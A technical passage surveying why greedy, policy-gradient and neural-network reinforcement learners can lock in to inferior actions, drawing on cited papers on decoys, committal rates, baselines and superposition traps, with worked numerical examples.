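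If the low-A model had put B at 0.51, the learner would take about 6,000 pulls to return to A. A candidate that is nearly a decoy can therefore keep a learner on the worse action for longer than a training run, even though the theorem guarantees logarithmic regret in the long run.

### Why the guaranteed probability is so small

Slivkins and colleagues combined two events to show that a greedy learner can stay on a decoy arm forever. Here Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between the decoy and any other candidate on any arm.

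- **Misleading warm-up samples:** for every arm except the decoy arm, the warm-up reward lands within Γ/2 of the decoy's false value.
- **A stable average:** the decoy arm's average reward stays within Γ/2 of its true value in every later round.

If both events happen, the decoy fits the data at least as well as any rival on every arm, and strictly better on at least one, because wherever a rival differs from it, the difference is at least Γ. The learner therefore pulls the decoy arm, which adds no data about the other arms, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. The two events concern different arms, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

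The proof guarantees that p is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)). In the three-arm example, Γ is 0.4 and K/Γ² is about 19. If the unspecified constant is 1, the guaranteed probability is about 7 in a billion, while the actual probability is 64%. The proof requires much stricter conditions than the decoy does. In the example, A's average only has to fall below 0.5 at some point, and B's rewards don't have to be stable.

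Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of lock-in that their result guarantees may be very small, and list better bounds for particular structures as an open problem. The result shows where lock-in is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens. They also give a partial version for infinite lists of models, in which the learner may switch between models forever while pulling the same arm.

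### How often greedy and nearly greedy learners fail

Much better estimates exist for two arms with no link between them. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who choose between two products after seeing all earlier reviews. Each customer chooses once and has no interest in gathering information for others, so together they act like a single greedy learner.

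If every customer picks the product with the higher average rating, the probability that all but a few end up with the worse one is at least proportional to the gap in quality between the products. This lower bound rises with the gap because the mistake lasts only if the worse product's average never dips below the better product's, which stays fixed while nobody buys it. When the products are close in quality, such dips are common, and each one leads customers to try the better product again.

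Earlier arguments gave a far weaker lower bound on the probability of failure because they relied on the case in which every initial sample of the better arm is 0. If that arm pays off 60% of the time, the chance of 100 zeros in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the worse arm pays off 50% of the time and each arm gets 100 initial pulls, a lasting mistake occurs in about 1% of runs. Banihashem and colleagues essentially removed the bound's exponential dependence on the number of initial samples. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the failure probability as substantial even with many initial samples.

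How many initial samples are enough depends on the gap between the arms' mean rewards. With 1,000 initial pulls of each arm, the chance that the better arm's observed average is 0.5 or lower is less than one in a billion.

Banihashem and colleagues also considered customers who are only approximately greedy. Each customer may rate an arm anywhere within a confidence interval around its observed average. After n samples, the interval has a half-width proportional to √(η/n) and contains the true average with probability at least 1 − e^(−2η). This model covers optimists, pessimists, customers who give recent reviews more weight, and some who choose partly at random.

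For all of them, the failure probability is at least e^(−O(η)). So for any fixed η, regret still grows linearly. The bound can't be improved much, because customers who always use the top of the interval have regret of at most order

T · e^(−Ω(η)) + η

over T choices, where Ω(η) stands for at least a constant times η. Widening the interval therefore makes failure exponentially rarer, but only an interval that widens with the length of the run prevents it. The standard algorithm UCB1, which pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence limit, in effect uses an η that grows with log T.

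Pessimistic customers, however pessimistic, have a failure probability similar to that of plain greedy ones. But a few optimists help a lot. If only a fraction q of customers use the top of the interval, the second term in the regret bound grows to η/q, while the first keeps the same form.

Greedy learning can also succeed when very many arms are close to the best, because a learner that wrongly abandons one good arm may still find another that is almost as good. Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier work in which the greedy learner's regret grows more slowly than T when the arms' averages are drawn uniformly at random and there are many more than √T arms.

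### Why most structures have decoys

Richer links between arms do not necessarily protect a greedy learner. For several widely studied structures, restricted to finitely many parameter and reward values, Slivkins and colleagues found that almost all instances have decoys. Here "almost all" excludes cases such as those near the edge of the allowed parameter values.

In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The arm (1, 1) has an average reward of 0.8, and the arm (1, −1) has an average of 0.4. The false weights 0.2 and −0.2 also give (1, −1) an average of 0.4, but make it the best arm. The general construction likewise flips the sign of the smallest weight and adjusts the sizes so that the new best arm keeps its true average.

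In a Lipschitz bandit, the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. In a decoy, a mediocre arm can have its true value while the values of all other arms decrease with their distance from it.

For polynomial rewards, a decoy is the true reward curve shifted sideways by one step and lowered until its peak touches the original curve. If the true curve is a parabola that falls by the square of the distance from its peak, and the step is 0.1, the decoy arm earns only 0.01 less per trial than the best arm. So although almost every instance has a decoy, greedy learning doesn't always lose much reward.

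### How varied contexts can rescue a greedy learner

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees information about the situation, such as facts about a customer, before each choice. A decoy now has to match the truth on the action the learner's policy chooses in every context, which is much harder if the contexts vary.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that a problem has no decoys if rewards are linear in the features, all arms share the same weights, and each arm's features vary in every direction from one round to the next. Whichever arm the learner picks, the reward gives it a new equation for the weights, and over time it has enough to solve for all of them. It then also knows the value of the arms it has avoided.

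Even tiny variation in the features is enough in principle, but learning is slower. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which random noise with standard deviation σ perturbs the features, and the greedy learner's regret over T rounds is at most of order √T/σ, up to logarithmic factors.

Varied contexts help a greedy learner when it can use what it learns about its chosen actions to estimate the rewards of the others, which requires a rule with a limited number of shared parameters. They do not help if an arm's reward depends on a weight that affects no other arm, because a learner that avoids this arm gets no information about the weight, however much the other contexts vary. They also fail to help in almost all Lipschitz contextual bandits, because rewards in one region give little information about rewards in distant ones.

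Experimental results are also mixed. Slivkins and colleagues mention large-scale tests in which greedy learning performed well in some settings and exploration was necessary in others.

### Decoys in sequential tasks

When a task has several steps, the learner also has to find out where its actions lead. *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) extends the idea of decoys to greedy least-squares value iteration. This algorithm describes each state-action pair by a list of features, φ(s, a), and estimates the action's value as a weighted sum of them. Before each episode, it fits the weights to all past data by regression, working backwards from the last step. It then acts greedily on these estimates during the episode.

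A decoy for an inferior policy π is another environment in which π is optimal and produces exactly the same probabilities for every sequence of states, actions and rewards as in the true environment. The agent therefore can't tell the two environments apart using data gathered under π, however long training lasts. A problem is self-identifiable if no inferior policy that the algorithm could adopt has a decoy.

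Saravanan and Salla translated this into a condition on the features. They proved that if π has a decoy, then at some step there is a combination of features u such that

u · φ(s, π(s)) = 0

in essentially every state s that π visits, while u · φ(s, a) is not zero for some other action a in some of those states. The regression gets no information about the weight on this combination, because it is always zero in the data. But that weight affects how the untried action compares with the chosen one.

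The converse also requires that the set of possible environments contain the decoy. Saravanan and Salla showed that this assumption holds for value tables if one state is a dead end. In the decoy, every action that departs from π leads to the dead end, where there is no reward. Since each action in a table has its own entry, any untried action in a visited state satisfies the condition above. Every inferior deterministic policy in this setting therefore has a decoy.

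Their example of failure has two steps. In the first step, action 0 leads to a room with a reward of 0.5, and action 1 leads to a room with a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero, and the algorithm breaks ties in favour of action 0. After the first episode, it has received a reward of 0.5 for action 0, while its estimate for action 1 is still zero, so it never tries action 1. Its regret over K episodes is therefore K/2. Adding noise to the 0.5 reward, so that it is either 0 or 1, doesn't change the expected regret.

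If the algorithm instead breaks ties in favour of action 1, it finds the better room in the first episode and has no regret, although the decoy still exists. If it chooses action 0 with probability q in that first tie, its expected regret is qK/2. So a decoy makes lock-in possible, but whether it happens also depends on chance and the algorithm's details.

For self-identifiable problems, Saravanan and Salla proved that regret is of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that updating any linear value function gives another linear one, that the set of environments is rich enough in the sense above, and that the optimal weights are bounded. They also assume that a quantity they call leverage is finite. Leverage is large when the learner's data provide little information about how other actions compare. If the only informative state occurs in a fraction p of episodes, leverage is at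 least 1/√p, so a state seen once in 10,000 episodes multiplies the regret bound by about 100. Regret becomes logarithmic if every inferior policy can also be clearly improved in states it visits often enough.

Greedy learning can succeed even when the features don't vary in every direction. In one of the paper's examples, the better action's features are twice those of the worse action. Taking the worse action reveals the one weight that matters, even though another feature is always zero. The paper proves these results, and its supplement proposes simulations and lists their expected outcomes.

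### Why dull actions hold a learner longer

In bandits without a known structure, noise in an inferior arm's rewards can help a greedy learner escape from that arm. Suppose a learner averages all the rewards from each arm, and its estimate for the better arm is stuck at 0.1 below the inferior arm's true mean reward. It returns to the better arm only if its average for the inferior arm falls below that estimate. This never happens if the inferior arm's reward is constant. If the rewards are normally distributed, it happens at some point in about 75% of runs when the standard deviation is 0.5, and in about 87% when it is 1.

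Noise also drives the learner away from good arms. If the better arm's true average is 0.1 above the other arm's estimate, and its rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the learner leaves it at least once in the same 87% of runs. The learner therefore tends to leave arms with variable rewards and stay on those with steady ones. Vivanti calls this the "boring policy trap". In his account, variable rewards act as implicit exploration, which steady rewards don't provide.

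In an extreme case, all 100 of his simulated Q-learners ended up on an arm that always pays 0. When he added zero-mean noise to the rewards of low-variance choices, most learners ended up on the better arm. The noise did not change either arm's average reward, which supports the idea that the difference in variance caused the trap.

The simulation is only an illustration, because Vivanti chose the settings to show the effect. The published settings also don't fully explain the result. With the stated discount of 0.95, the better arm's estimate should stay around 20 with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so it would practically never fall below zero. If each pull counted as a complete episode, with no later rewards to add, the estimate would stay around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and it would eventually fall below zero.

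*Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the same simulation, notes that a very small learning rate makes the trap rare unless the arms are close, because each estimate then averages over many more rewards. If each pull is a complete episode, cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces the estimate's standard deviation from 0.4 to about 0.13. The estimate must then fall eight standard deviations, instead of two and a half, to dip below zero, but the learner also takes about ten times as long to respond to new evidence.

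## Policy-gradient learners that commit without a schedule

A policy-gradient learner adjusts its action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that brought more reward than average. It draws its next action from the updated probabilities, so exploration shrinks as a side effect of learning, at a speed that depends on the step size and the rewards. Unlike the value-based learners described so far, it has no epsilon or temperature for a designer to decay.

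A policy-gradient learner can lock in to an inferior action even if it keeps no value estimates. If it happens to sample that action several times early on, and each sample makes the action more likely, the better action's probability can fall so fast that the learner never samples it again.

### The two-armed bandit algorithm

The simplest learner of this kind comes from mathematical psychology, and engineers later reinvented it. It draws arm A with probability X and arm B with probability 1 − X. If the arm it draws succeeds, X moves a fraction γ of the remaining distance towards that arm:

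A succeeds: X ← X + γ(1 − X)

B succeeds: X ← X − γX

If the arm fails, X stays the same. Suppose A succeeds with probability p_A and B with a lower probability p_B. One trial then changes X by γ(p_A − p_B)X(1 − X) on average, which is positive whenever X is strictly between 0 and 1. A learner that followed this average would always end up choosing A.

A real learner may not settle on A. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, call the algorithm fallible if X converges to 0 with positive probability, and infallible if this has probability zero from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1. In many learning algorithms, random noise moves the learner away from a bad resting point. Here both the noise and the average push towards A fade as X approaches 0, so nothing moves the learner away once it gets there.

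Lamberton and colleagues considered steps that shrink according to γₙ = (C/(n + C))^α, with α above 0 and at most 1. They proved that the algorithm is infallible if and only if

α = 1 and C ≤ 1/p_B

With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, failure therefore becomes possible once C exceeds 2. This threshold follows from the summability rule. Suppose the learner draws only B from some trial on. Each success of B multiplies X, the probability of drawing A, by 1 − γ, so an average trial multiplies it by 1 − 0.5γ. With γ = C/(n + C), X falls roughly as 1/n^(C/2). If C is above 2, these probabilities have a finite sum, and the learner may never return to A.

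The threshold depends on how often the worse arm succeeds, not on the gap between the arms. A fairly good inferior arm is more dangerous than a useless one because the learner has more chances to reinforce it.

With a constant step the algorithm is always fallible. From a starting probability x, it fails with probability at least

(1 − x)^(1/(p_B γ))

For the same two arms, with x = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, this bound is about one in a million. It is very loose, since a standard diffusion approximation puts the actual probability near 14%. Cutting γ to 0.01 lowers that estimate to about 3 in 100 million, but learning then takes roughly ten times as long. If the two arms are equally good, a learner with a constant step still commits fully to one of them, selected purely by chance.

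Since p_B is at most 1, a designer who knows nothing about the arms can always safely choose C = 1. Lamberton and Pagès showed in *How fast is the bandit?* that the worse arm's probability then falls only as 1/n^(p_A − p_B). In this example that is 1/n^0.1, so each tenfold reduction takes ten billion times as many trials. With C = 2, the largest safe value, the probability falls as either 1/n^0.2 or 1/n^1.2, depending on the run. A larger C generally speeds up convergence until the algorithm becomes fallible. They also showed that a learner that ends up on the worse arm has drawn the better one only finitely often, so this failure is lock-in in the strict sense.

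### How fast a learner commits

Current policy-gradient methods usually store a preference θ(a) for each action and draw action a with probability π(a) proportional to e^θ(a). This looks like softmax exploration, but a preference is not an estimate of reward. After drawing action a and receiving reward R, the basic method, softmax policy gradient, makes the updates

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η(1 − π(a))R

θ(b) ← θ(b) − ηπ(b)R for every other action b

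where η is the learning rate. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected reward.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the committal rate, a measure of how aggressively a policy-gradient method commits to an action. It describes how quickly the probability of all other actions, 1 − π(a), falls when the learner draws the same action a on every trial. The committal rate is the largest power α (formally, the supremum) for which this probability falls at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of trials. If the probability falls exponentially, the rate is infinite.

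They proved that a method can converge to the best action with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action that starts with a nonzero probability. Their analysis assumes noiseless rewards, so the only randomness is in which action the learner draws. The probability of drawing an action a forever is the product of the values π(a) takes while the learner draws only a. By the summability rule, this product is positive exactly when the probabilities left to the other actions have a finite sum, which is why the threshold is 1.

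Softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its update contains the factor 1 − π(a), so each further draw of a moves the preferences less as the learner commits. With two actions, and a fixed reward r for the one that the learner keeps drawing, the other action's probability after t draws is about

1/(2ηrt)

Two popular refinements of policy gradient stop the updates from shrinking as the policy commits to an action. Natural policy gradient drops the factor 1 − π(a) and divides the reward by π(a), the probability of the drawn action, while normalised policy gradient makes every step the same length. In both, each repetition of an action raises its preference by at least a fixed amount, so the total probability of the other actions falls exponentially.

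| Method | Probability left to the other actions after t draws of the same one | Can it lock in for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit algorithm, constant step | falls exponentially | yes |
| Two-armed bandit algorithm, step C/(n + C) | about 1/t^(C·p_B) | only if C·p_B > 1 |
| Softmax policy gradient, constant learning rate | about 1/t | no |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | falls exponentially | yes |
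| Normalised policy gradient | falls exponentially | yes |

The second row shows that the condition of Lamberton and colleagues, C ≤ 1/p_B, amounts to a committal rate of at most 1.

If the learner could compute the exact gradient, the ranking of these methods would be reversed. Natural and normalised gradients would converge to the best action exponentially fast, while the gap between softmax policy gradient's expected reward and the best action's would shrink only as 1/t. Mei and colleagues showed that when the learner has to estimate the gradient from the actions it samples, both faster methods can converge to any action with positive probability.

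A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, since a learner that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off for methods that commit to some inferior action as fast as to the best one. Under a mild further condition, such a method can't both reach the best action with probability 1 and have any chance of converging faster than 1/t. They suggest this trade-off explains why TRPO and PPO, two widely used methods they describe as based on natural gradients, give such different results from one random seed to the next. It is also a reason to train several learners and keep the best. If five learners each have an independent 20% chance of failing, all five fail about 0.03% of the time.

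### Baselines with equal variance and different outcomes

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which action is best, but it makes the learner commit sooner, because a larger r in the formula above makes the other action's probability fall faster. Designers usually subtract a number, called a baseline, from each reward before the update. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action drawn. The textbook reason for using a baseline is that it can reduce the variance of the updates.

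In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated a baseline's effect on variance from its effect on commitment. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b*, so the baselines b* + 1/2 and b* − 1/2 give the same variance. They compared the two using natural policy gradient on three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, with 15 runs for each baseline. The learner started with a probability of about 0.6% for the best arm, 12% for the second and 88% for the worst.

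With the lower baseline, the learner quickly became deterministic, and in some runs it settled on the arm that pays 0.7. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended on the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. The minimum-variance baseline b* also produced some failures, but the average reward under the current policy, another common baseline, produced none.

The sign of the reward after subtracting the baseline determines whether the learner becomes more or less likely to repeat a draw. If the baseline is 0.5, drawing the second arm gives 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, so the learner draws it more often. If the baseline is 0.85, the same draw gives −0.15, so the learner draws it less often, while a draw of the best arm gives +0.15. Chung and colleagues proved that on a bandit like this one, the minimum-variance baseline leads to an inferior arm with positive probability, whereas a baseline between the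 two highest rewards leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance. However, the designer has to know the best arm's approximate reward to choose such a baseline.

In their simplest case, one arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the baseline is −1. Even the worthless arm's reward is 1 above the baseline, so drawing that arm makes the learner more likely to draw it again. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the learners converged to the worthless arm. A calculation with a step size of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities shows why. If the learner keeps drawing the worthless arm, the better arm's probability falls from 50% to 27%, then to 16%, 9% and 6%. These probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so some learners, about 24%, never draw the better arm.

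The average reward works well as a baseline because it approaches the reward of whichever action the learner commits to. Once the learner draws action a nearly all the time, the difference between a's reward and the average shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other actions. Updates from drawing a shrink with it, which restores the slowdown that natural policy gradient had removed. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) confirms that, with noise-free rewards, this baseline can make natural policy gradient converge to the best action, and attributes the improvement more to slower commitment than to lower variance.

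A baseline can also slow a learner's escape from a bad start. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran softmax policy gradient on ten arms, with the best arm starting at a probability of 2% or 3%. Subtracting a baseline, the average of past rewards, slowed learning. The learner mostly drew an inferior arm at first, so the baseline was close to that arm's reward. When the learner did draw the best arm, the update used only the small difference between the best arm's reward and the baseline.

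Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with many states, a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. Two nearby rooms had goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest had one worth 1. They averaged over 50 runs and calculated the value of each sampled action exactly, so noisy returns can't explain the differences. Lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner. With a baseline 1 below b*, the learner got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines brought more reward, but the policy stayed too random to become fully optimal.

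### Drawing actions from a separate policy

In all these failures, the learner collects its data with the same policy it is improving. Chung and colleagues instead draw actions from a separate behaviour policy and divide each reward by that policy's probability of choosing the action, a correction known as importance sampling. If the behaviour policy draws an action half as often, each draw counts twice as much, so the average update stays the same.

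Let εₜ be the lowest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action on trial t. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient converges in probability to the best action, with any bounded baseline, if

t · εₜ² → ∞

The proof assumes bounded rewards and a single best action. An exploration floor satisfies the condition, and so does εₜ = 1/t^(1/3), which still gives every action a 1% chance at trial one million. A schedule of 1/t passes the summability test but fails this condition. The condition is stricter because it comes from a bound on the noise in the corrected rewards, which grow large when the behaviour policy rarely draws an action. The condition is sufficient, but schedules that explore less might also work.

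The policy being trained can become deterministic while the behaviour policy keeps exploring, much as Q-learning can learn the right values from random behaviour. The learner still gives up reward to explore while it trains. Importance sampling also doesn't reduce variance everywhere. In a three-armed bandit, Chung and colleagues examined a behaviour policy that follows the current policy half the time and chooses at random otherwise. It increased the variance when the current policy was close to uniform and reduced it near the deterministic policies, where learners get stuck. They also acknowledge that importance sampling has a reputation for making training unstable in reinforcement learning generally.

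### Convergence at any constant learning rate

Softmax policy gradient needs no separate behaviour policy to converge on a bandit problem. Mei and colleagues proved in 2023 that it reaches the best of K arms with probability 1, even with noisy rewards, if the learning rate is a constant no larger than about

Δ²/(40 K^(3/2) R³)

where Δ is the smallest difference between any two arms' average rewards and R is the largest possible size of a reward. *Small steps no more* (2025), by Mei and several of the same co-authors, removed the limit. The later proof covers every constant learning rate, however large, provided that no two arms have the same average reward.

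The core of the argument is a proof by contradiction that the learner can't draw one action forever:

1. Suppose that from some trial on, the learner draws only action a. By an extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the probabilities of all other actions then have a finite sum.
2. Each draw of a changes its preference by at most a constant times 1 − π(a), which is the combined probability of those other actions. The total change in a's preference is therefore finite.
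3. The other preferences also change by a finite total, so all preferences stay within fixed limits.
4. Every action then keeps a probability above some positive number. These probabilities have an infinite sum, which contradicts the first step.

The learner therefore draws at least two actions infinitely often. Suppose the best action isn't among them. The worst action among them has a lower mean reward than the policy's average, so its preference drifts downwards, while the best action's preference stays bounded. The worst action's probability then can't keep growing relative to the best action's. But it would have to if the learner drew the worst action infinitely often and the best only finitely often. So the learner must draw the best action infinitely often too, and its probability eventually goes to 1.

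This is compatible with the failures described above because the updates differ. In the two-armed bandit algorithm or natural policy gradient, a constant step removes a fixed share of the remaining exploration each time an action is repeated and reinforced. In softmax policy gradient, the changes shrink even with a constant learning rate. Softmax policy gradient also differs from softmax exploration with a falling temperature, where the schedule keeps making the learner greedier even when it has gathered no new data about an arm.

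The theorem covers bandits only, and its authors list tasks with several states and neural networks as open problems.

### How long "eventually" can be

A guarantee of convergence with probability 1 does not limit how long convergence takes. *Small steps no more* tested a learner on four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, with ten runs of a million trials at each learning rate. All the runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best arm at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The 2023 theorem would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007 for this problem.

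A single update can cause such a delay. At a learning rate of 1,000, if the first draw is the second-best arm and it gives a reward of exactly 0.05, every other arm's probability falls from 25% to about 2 × 10⁻²². The sum of the later probabilities is still infinite, as the theorem requires, but the learner has practically no chance of drawing another arm within a million trials.

Less extreme learning rates can also cause long delays. In the two-action formula, with a learning rate of 10 and a fixed reward of 0.5, the probability of drawing the neglected action on trial t is 1/(10t). A learner that has drawn only the inferior action for 1,000 trials would have to continue to about trial 10¹³ to have a 90% chance of drawing the other action at least once. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability is about 10/t, and the learner would have the same chance by about trial 1,260.

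A small learning rate also has drawbacks. For the arms with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the 2023 theorem requires a learning rate of about 0.00009. It bounds the expected loss on trial t by a constant divided by t, where the constant is at least 90,000. The loss per trial can never exceed 0.1, so the bound is uninformative for the first 900,000 trials. Mei and colleagues also proved that for some problems and starting points, the learner makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability. In their runs from bad starts, the learner plateaued for a long time before finding the best arm.

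The learning rate is much harder to choose when there are more than two arms. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous-time approximation of softmax policy gradient. With two arms, a learning rate slightly below the gap between their mean rewards gives nearly the best possible regret. But suppose there are two good arms, separated by a small gap Δ, and many others that are worse by 1. As the learner abandons the bad arms, their probability shifts unevenly to the two good ones. A small random lead grows, so the learner in effect chooses between the good arms before it has enough data to tell them apart. By the time the bad arms have negligible probability, one good arm has nearly all of it. If that arm is the worse of the two, the learner is left with a two-armed problem in which the better arm starts with very little probability.

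Lattimore proved that on such problems regret grows linearly over the whole run unless the learning rate is of order Δ² or smaller, where Δ is the gap. For a gap of 0.01, that means a learning rate of order 0.0001 or smaller. The number of arms needed for this result grows only logarithmically with the run's length, so a moderate number can sustain the loss over a very long run.

For learning rates slightly below order Δ², Lattimore's upper bound on regret is of order

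k ln k · ln n / η

for k arms and n trials. He extended it to ordinary discrete trials in Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*. For ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million trials, the continuous-time version allows a learning rate of about 0.00004. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, the bound is then about 7 million, while a learner that always chose an arm worse by 1 would lose only 1 million. The guarantee is therefore of no practical use at this length.

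The second paper also reports that in 2025 Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in the 2023 proof, and that fixing it probably weakens the regret guarantee from logarithmic to a power of the logarithm. They also showed that if the learning rate is above 3 ln 3/(k − 1), or about 0.37 for ten arms, expected regret grows at least as fast as n^(2/3) on at least one bandit problem with large gaps. This is consistent with convergence with probability 1, because each run may settle on the best arm after some random delay, but if a few runs have extremely long delays, they dominate the average.

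Both *Small steps no more* and Lattimore's discrete-time analysis suggest raising the learning rate over time, the reverse of the usual practice. Small steps protect the learner while it can't yet tell the arms apart, and larger steps speed up the final convergence once the best arm is safely ahead. But, as Lattimore points out, the learner can't observe when the best arm is ahead, because it doesn't know which arm is best.

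## Neural networks that fit the chosen behaviour and misjudge the rest

A table gives each action in each state its own entry, so a new sample of a neglected action corrects only that action's estimate. A neural network stores all its estimates in one shared set of weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the average squared error over the data. If an action supplies 1% of the data, a squared error of 1 on that action adds about as much to the average as a squared error of 0.01 on everything else.

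A network can therefore fit its data well and still rank the actions wrongly, even if the learner keeps trying them all. The data that could expose the mistake exist, unlike with a decoy, but they carry too little weight.

### An example with three features in two dimensions

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This does little harm if the overlapping features rarely occur together, but when they do, the value of one distorts the network's estimate of the other. In reinforcement learning, the policy affects which features occur together. In the September 2026 preprint *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues showed that this can keep a learner on the worse of two actions even when its network fits the data as well as any network of that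 size could.

In their example, the agent chooses between two branches, S and E. The environment then activates two of three features, each with a random value of mean 0 and variance 1. On S, the active pair is equally likely to be features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3. On E, it is equally likely to be features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. The agent must report both active values, and its reward is a fixed amount (0 on S, 0.5 on E) minus the squared errors of its report.

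The agent must first compress what it observes into two numbers. It assigns each feature a direction in a plane, multiplies each direction by its feature's value, and adds up the results. To report a feature, it projects the sum onto that feature's direction. If two features are active and their directions are perpendicular, both reports are exact. But three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, so some features must overlap.

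If the agent always chooses S, features 1 and 2 never occur together. The best code gives them the same direction and puts feature 3 at a right angle to it, which makes every report on S exact. On E, features 1 and 2 are both active half the time. When they are, the code contains only their sum, and the agent reports that sum for each of them. The expected squared error is then 1 for each feature, or 2 in total, so the average error over E's two pairs is 1. The return of E is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

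| Code fitted to | Features that share a direction | Return of S | Return of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

With the first code, S earns 0 and E earns −0.5. If the agent switched to E and refitted its code, still using two dimensions, it would earn 0.5. Trying E once doesn't reveal this, because the agent judges E with a code that suits S. The estimate of −0.5 is correct for that code, because the agent hasn't learned what to do after choosing E. Learning that would make it worse on S.

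### Two stable policies and a tipping point

Occasional visits to E don't necessarily help. If the agent chooses E with probability p, fitting the code means minimising

p·g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p)·g₂₃

where g is the squared overlap of two features' directions, 1 if they lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. With p at 10%, letting features 1 and 2 share a direction costs 0.1, while letting 2 and 3 share costs 0.9. Shi and colleagues proved that the code that suits S remains exactly optimal until p reaches (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. By symmetry, the code that suits E is optimal once p exceeds about 62%. In between, the best code is a compromise.

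They then let the policy shift gradually towards whichever branch has the higher return, while the code stays optimal for the current policy. With E's fixed reward at 0.5, the two branches have equal returns when p is about 43.6%. This point is unstable, so an agent that starts by choosing E 43% of the time drifts to S and stays there, while one that starts at 44% drifts to E. The average return rises in both cases, so steady improvement doesn't show which branch an agent will end up on.

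An exploration floor removes the trap only if it is very high, because the forced trials must make up enough of the training data to change the shared code. Under epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.6, the agent takes the non-greedy branch in 30% of trials. An agent with a separate code for each branch would soon learn that E is better. With the shared code, 30% is below the 38% threshold, so E keeps its return of −0.5 and the agent keeps preferring S.

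Shi and colleagues showed that such traps exist for some pair distributions whenever there are at least two dimensions and more features than dimensions. If every feature must also be equally common on both branches, the task needs at least four features. The trap persists if the code adapts gradually instead of instantly. It also persists if the agent learns separate weights for reading out the features, but E's fixed advantage must then be smaller. With noise of variance σ² in the code, the limit drops from 1 to 1/(1 + σ²)².

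### How much training weight the better action needs

Shi and colleagues also derived a bound for any finite number of actions, without assuming anything about feature directions. Let qₐ be action a's return under the shared code, and q̄ₐ its return if the code were fitted to that action alone. Then for any two actions a and b,

|(qₐ − q_b) − (q̄ₐ − q̄_b)| ≤ (Ψ + κ) / min(xₐ, x_b)

Here xₐ is action a's share of the training weight. Ψ is the smallest average excess loss, relative to fitting each action separately, that any shared code can achieve at those shares, and κ is how far the actual fit falls short of the best one. Because the formula divides by the smaller share, a rare action can have a large error even when the average error is small.

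In the three-feature example with p at 10%, Ψ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1/0.1 = 1. The actual distortion is also 1, since E's lead of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 0.5. The less often the learner chooses an action, the smaller the average error that can reverse its ranking. If the learner chooses an action 1% of the time and the action's true lead is 0.5, an average excess loss of 0.005 can be enough to reverse the ranking.

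The bound suggests a remedy. In experience replay, the learner stores past observations in a buffer and continues to train on them, so an action's weight in training need not fall along with its current frequency. Suppose the learner mixes a fraction α of stored data, in fixed proportions, into its training data. Shi and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the best action if that action's share of the training weight always stays above

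(J + κ) / (Δ − ζ)

J is the smallest excess loss that any shared code can achieve on its worst-served action. Δ is the best action's lead when each action has its own code, and ζ is an upper bound on the error in comparing returns. The learner must also start with a nonzero probability of choosing the best action.

The condition is sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. In the three-feature example, with exact fitting and exact returns, J is 0.4375 and Δ is 0.5, so the theorem requires E to have 87.5% of the training weight, but any share above the tipping point of 43.6% is enough. If 90% of the training weight comes from a buffer split equally between S and E, E's share never falls below 45% and the agent moves to E. It then earns only about 0.24, because its code is still fitted partly to the stored data from S. Once the agent has settled on E, it can drop the replay, refit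 its code and earn the full 0.5.

### Tests of the trap in trained networks

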